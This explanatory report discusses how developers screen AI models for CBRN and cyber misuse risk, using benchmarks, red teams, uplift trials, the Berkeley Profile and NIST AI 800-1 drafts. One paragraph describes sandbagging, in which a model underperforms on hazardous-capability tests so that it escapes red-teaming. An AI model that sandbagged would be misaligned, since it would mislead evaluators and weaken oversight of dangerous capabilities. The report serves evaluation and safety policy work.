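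But they object to relying on it alone, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers may release any model that makes an attacker at most 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. After ten releases at that limit, the attacker is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed, even though every model passed. Raman and colleagues call this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy", above all for open-weight models. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

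Internet search is a steadier baseline and captures the combined effect of successive models. Raman and colleagues consider it appropriate to start with, especially for potential attackers with little technical training, who are relatively numerous. For skilled attackers, they suggest also comparing the model with textbooks and technical documents that aren't freely available online.

But the internet changes too, and search engines now provide AI-written answers. Hong and colleagues blocked these for their control group, and Zhang and colleagues told theirs to use a search view without them. Some companies have instead tied the baseline to a date. OpenAI's framework refers to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's October 2024 policy referred to the web of about 2023. A fixed date keeps the baseline constant, but researchers can't easily give a control group the internet as it was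 years ago.

Reflection AI concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material uplift. Almost every participant scored zero, which suggests that the task remained very hard with either model, but also means that the trial couldn't detect smaller gains. The trial had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure uplift over search.

A third group would let a trial use both baselines. Suppose participants score 20 on average with internet search, 38 with an existing model and 40 with the new one. The new model is only 5% better than the existing one, so withholding it would achieve little while the existing model remains available. But participants score twice as high with the new model as with search, and a developer who compared only the two models would miss this.

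## The advice to developers and its relation to NIST guidance

"Benchmark Early and Red Team Often" bases its advice to developers on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for all kinds of AI systems. The framework has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Two-step screening belongs mainly to Measure but relies on the other three.

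| Function | What it covers | Questions for two-step screening |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles and responsibilities | Who runs the tests, and who can stop a release? |
| Map | Identifying risks in context | Which attacks should the tests cover, and how much risk is too much? |
| Measure | Rating the system's safety and other qualities | What do the benchmarks and red teams find? |
| Manage | Deciding which risks to reduce, avoid or accept | Should the developer continue, change the model or stop? |

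The Berkeley Profile (January 2025) adapts this framework to foundation models. Barrett and colleagues wrote it mainly for developers of the largest models, and they single out nine steps as the minimum for anyone who uses it. One step is for an organization to take on the risk-management tasks that it has much better information about, or is much better able to do, than others. Tasks involving dangerous capabilities will usually fall to the original developer, since a company that builds an app on someone else's closed model can rarely test the model without its safeguards.

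### One model under the Berkeley Profile

Suppose a developer plans a model larger than its last one. Before training, it sets the level of risk it will not accept (Map 1.5 in the framework's numbering). It also lists foreseeable misuses of the model, such as for CBRN or cyber weapons (Map 1.1), and considers whether any could be catastrophic (Map 5.1). It is better to set the limit this early because a developer that has already paid for training has a financial reason to choose a limit the model meets.

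The developer then scales the model up in increments (Manage 1.3), and each increment is a natural point to rerun the benchmarks. Red teams look for dangerous capabilities by interacting extensively with the model (Measure 1.1). Barrett and colleagues want these teams to be separate enough from the developers to assess the model with relatively little bias. The developer also keeps tracking risks that have no good test (Measure 3.2), which would include the later stages of a biological attack.

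The developer reviews all of these steps at each major stage or investment, not just before release, and decides whether to go on (Manage 1.1). If the risk is unacceptable, the AI RMF advises safely stopping development and deployment until the developer can manage the risk. If the model passes, the developer can release it in stages and report the risks it found (Govern 4.2). The report can leave out details that would help an attacker, especially if auditors can see those details.

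The Profile's guidance covers much more than the testing procedure in the 2024 abstract. Unlike that procedure, its minimum steps include red teaming regardless of benchmark scores. A developer can follow both by using benchmarks to choose which intermediate versions to red-team and always red-teaming the version it plans to release. In the invented example with 20 versions, screening with a cut-off of 70 cost $520,000. If the release version scored below 70, red-teaming it as well would bring the total to $620,000.

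Version 1.1 of the Profile also gives more attention to sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test of hazardous capabilities than it could. Sandbagging especially undermines two-step screening, because a model that sandbags on the benchmark never reaches the red team. Red-teaming some low-scoring models helps only if the experts can elicit the capabilities that the benchmark missed.

The Profile left AI agents to future versions, and the Berkeley group published a separate profile for them in February 2026.

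### How much risk is too much

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Raman and colleagues wrote their 2025 recommendations partly in response. They discuss three kinds of threshold:

- **Compute thresholds** depend on how much calculation went into the model. They are easy to apply and have become a common first filter for regulators.
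- **Capability thresholds** depend on what the model can do. Two-step screening produces this kind of evidence.
- **Risk thresholds** depend on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.

A risk threshold is closest to what people care about, but Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range. Suppose experts estimate that releasing a model adds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. A limit of 1 in 10,000 falls inside that range, so the estimate doesn't show whether the model exceeds the limit. A developer who wants a margin of safety would have to assume that it does.

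Capability is easier to measure than risk, but the Berkeley group calls it an imperfect proxy. They recommend comparing a model with an appropriate base case to separate "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk. They also prefer setting "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data.

The group's concerns have also widened. A November 2024 draft defined intolerable misuse risks by capability. After workshops and other feedback, the February 2025 version added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, which a CBRN or cyber benchmark would not detect.

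### The two-step rule in NIST's guidance

On July 26, 2024, NIST released two documents relevant to this advice, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The first, AI 600-1, is a final companion to the AI RMF that covers generative AI in general. The Berkeley Profile incorporates some of its recommendations, such as contract clauses that let an organization evaluate its suppliers' AI processes. The second, AI 800-1, was released as a draft and covers only deliberate misuse, leaving problems such as bias and false answers to other guidance, including AI 600-1.

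NIST's 2024 draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, contains a version of the two-step rule. If the most accurate test is expensive, developers can first use cheaper ones that may show a model lacks dangerous capabilities. If these are inconclusive or suggest a risk, they should rely on more costly and precise tests. An endnote to this recommendation cites "Benchmark Early and Red Team Often", along with the WMDP paper and a cybersecurity benchmark.

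The citation shows that NIST knew the Berkeley paper and thought it relevant. The rule itself may have come from elsewhere, since the endnote follows a description of cheap tests rather than the whole rule. The Berkeley Profile in turn lists the NIST draft among its resources.

The two versions give different reasons for trusting a low score. The Berkeley proposal relies on a correlation between benchmark scores and red-team results, which somebody has to measure. NIST suggests testing the model on tasks that are easier for it than those requiring the dangerous capability, since a model that fails the easier tasks will presumably fail the harder ones. This needs no large study, but evaluators must judge well what is easy for a model, which may differ from what is easy for a person.

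Easy tests also stop being useful sooner. The second draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025), noted that tests simpler than the misuse task were often of limited use in chemistry and biology. Leading models already matched experts on them, so such tests could clear only weak models.

The 2025 draft keeps the two-step rule but no longer cites the Berkeley paper. It moves the idea of easier tasks to an appendix and recommends that developers test during training, after training, and again once the model is part of a product. This brings it closer to Berkeley's advice to benchmark often. Under both drafts, inconclusive results also lead to the costly test, so a model that refuses half of a benchmark's questions would get that test even if its score was low.

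The Berkeley paper uses red teams to measure what a model can contribute to an attack, whereas NIST's 2025 draft uses them to test whether attackers could get past safeguards. A developer could therefore get past a model's refusals in a NIST-style exercise without learning whether the model's answers would help an attacker. The draft's closest equivalent to Berkeley's closed red-team evaluation is "expert model assessment", in which specialists question a model and judge its answers.

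NIST's 2025 draft is less firm than its 2024 draft about stopping a model's release or development. In 2024, NIST asked developers to define a risk threshold for each kind of attacker and task, and suggested that they might have to cancel a release or not develop a model at all. In 2025, it instead asked them to match safeguards to expected capabilities, and mentioned modifying or delaying a release and, if necessary, delaying development. In both drafts, NIST recommended a margin of safety that is larger for more severe or less certain risks.

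### Chemical and biological tests

The 2025 draft is longer mostly because of its appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. The chemical and biological appendix describes four kinds of test: automated benchmarks, longer tasks such as writing a laboratory protocol, expert assessment, and uplift studies. NIST considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessment because they measure what people accomplish with the model.

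This in effect adds a third step to Berkeley's two. Amazon's trial of attack planning supports adding it, because experts' ratings of the model's answers did not predict which domain would show material uplift.

NIST also recommends checking scores on the longer tasks against uplift studies where possible, which resembles the comparison the Berkeley group wanted for benchmarks and red teams. Another suggestion reverses the order of two-step screening. A developer who runs a laboratory study every year could use it to find out which abilities matter, then write benchmark questions about them. For example, a benchmark built from the 2025 laboratory trial would test whether newer models still make mistakes in DNA assembly.

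For uplift studies, NIST recommends samples large enough to rule out a worrying effect. The laboratory trial's 153 participants were too few for that. NIST also recommends looking closely at unusually successful participants, since a few of them could be dangerous even if the average gain is small. Under this advice, the one very high score in Reflection AI's trial deserves more attention than the averages.

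Laboratory studies are expensive and need special facilities, so NIST offers two cheaper options. Developers can use safe tasks that need similar skills, such as making a harmless virus, or compare a new model with one that has already been through a laboratory study. In NIST's example, model A gave meaningful uplift in such a study. If model B does significantly worse than model A on laboratory troubleshooting questions, model B's developer might conclude that the model's risk is manageable.

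The comparison could save a small developer a lot of money, but the example is weak because model B can be much less capable than a dangerous model and still be dangerous. A safer approach would be to compare model B with a model that a large study had found to give little help, and to be reassured only if model B did no better. Even then, the conclusion depends on benchmark scores predicting uplift, and there is little evidence that they do.

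Like WMDP, the appendices don't cover radiological or nuclear weapons, although the draft's introduction names them. Developers therefore have less detailed guidance on the radiological domain, the only one in which Amazon's trial found material uplift.

### From cyber scores to cyber risk

Developers can test many cyber abilities directly, and the cyber appendix focuses on making those tests realistic. NIST recommends giving the model the tools a human expert would use and adjusting its instructions on a separate set of practice tasks. Otherwise, a low score may show only that the evaluators used the model badly.

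It also gives a rough method for estimating the risk from a capability. A model can increase the harm from cyber attacks by letting attackers attempt more of them, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or letting more people take part. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion to the number of attacks, it increases by 25%.

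The three effects can be multiplied for a simple estimate. If the success rate also rose from 10% to 12% and the number of attackers grew by a tenth, total harm would be 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.65 times the existing level. NIST cautions that real effects are unlikely to be this simple. Additional targets may be harder to break into, which would lower the figure, while easier attacks may attract more attackers, which would raise it. Still, the calculation includes how much time the task takes now and how much harm attackers already do, which a benchmark score does not measure.

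### Objections to the NIST drafts

In its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, argues that methods for measuring misuse risk are still limited. It asks NIST to provide technical guidance where it exists and to label the other practices "aspirational".

The 2024 draft already used that word for its objectives. The 2025 draft calls them "target" outcomes, but a new footnote acknowledges that the science may not yet allow developers to fully achieve some of them. The footnote concedes much of SIIA's point but doesn't identify which practices have reliable methods. Labels marking those practices would be useful, but developers might also treat them as permission to skip the tests for the risks they understand least, even though a risk that is hard to measure calls for a larger margin of safety.

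MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) welcomed the first draft's attention to measurement problems but asked for future guidance on accidents and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The 2025 draft still excludes accidents. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommended organizing the first draft's objectives by stage of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST kept seven objectives in much the same order but added a diagram that matches them to stages of development.

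The 2025 draft also puts more weight on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing tools already allow. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists this among the main changes. The draft differs most clearly here from the Berkeley group, who object to relying only on comparisons with existing tools.

### What remains in force

NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1 on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. The order was one of three authorities NIST cited for the guidance. Another, the National AI Initiative Act, survived the rescission because it is a statute. The comment period closed in March 2025. A March 2026 update to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, describes the draft as still active as of August 2025. The guidance is voluntary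 for developers.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the institute that wrote AI 800-1, released a draft on benchmarks, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. It recommends benchmarks particularly for organizations short of time, expertise or money, and Berkeley's framework uses them first for the same reason. The framework's two-step screening depends on when benchmarks are more or less useful than other tests, and CAISI asked for comments on that question.

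Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark scores. NIST tested its method on 22 models and three general benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Developers who use a cut-off need to account for this uncertainty. If a model gets 55 of 100 questions right, its score has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so a cut-off of 60 cannot reliably separate it from a model that scores 62. A developer could red-team every model whose margin of error includes the cut-off, at extra cost, or use a longer benchmark.

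NIST is also working on the problem of leaked questions. Wilson (2026) reports that a voluntary NIST program tests models on blind data that developers are not meant to use for training. The program starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet test for weapons or cyber attacks.

Guidance on red teaming has developed more slowly than guidance on benchmarks. AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks, though CAISI expects to publish guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to AI 800-2 for tests of AI agents and excludes red teaming. Developers still have to rely mainly on the unfinished AI 800-1 and the Berkeley Profile for red teaming, the expensive half of two-step screening.
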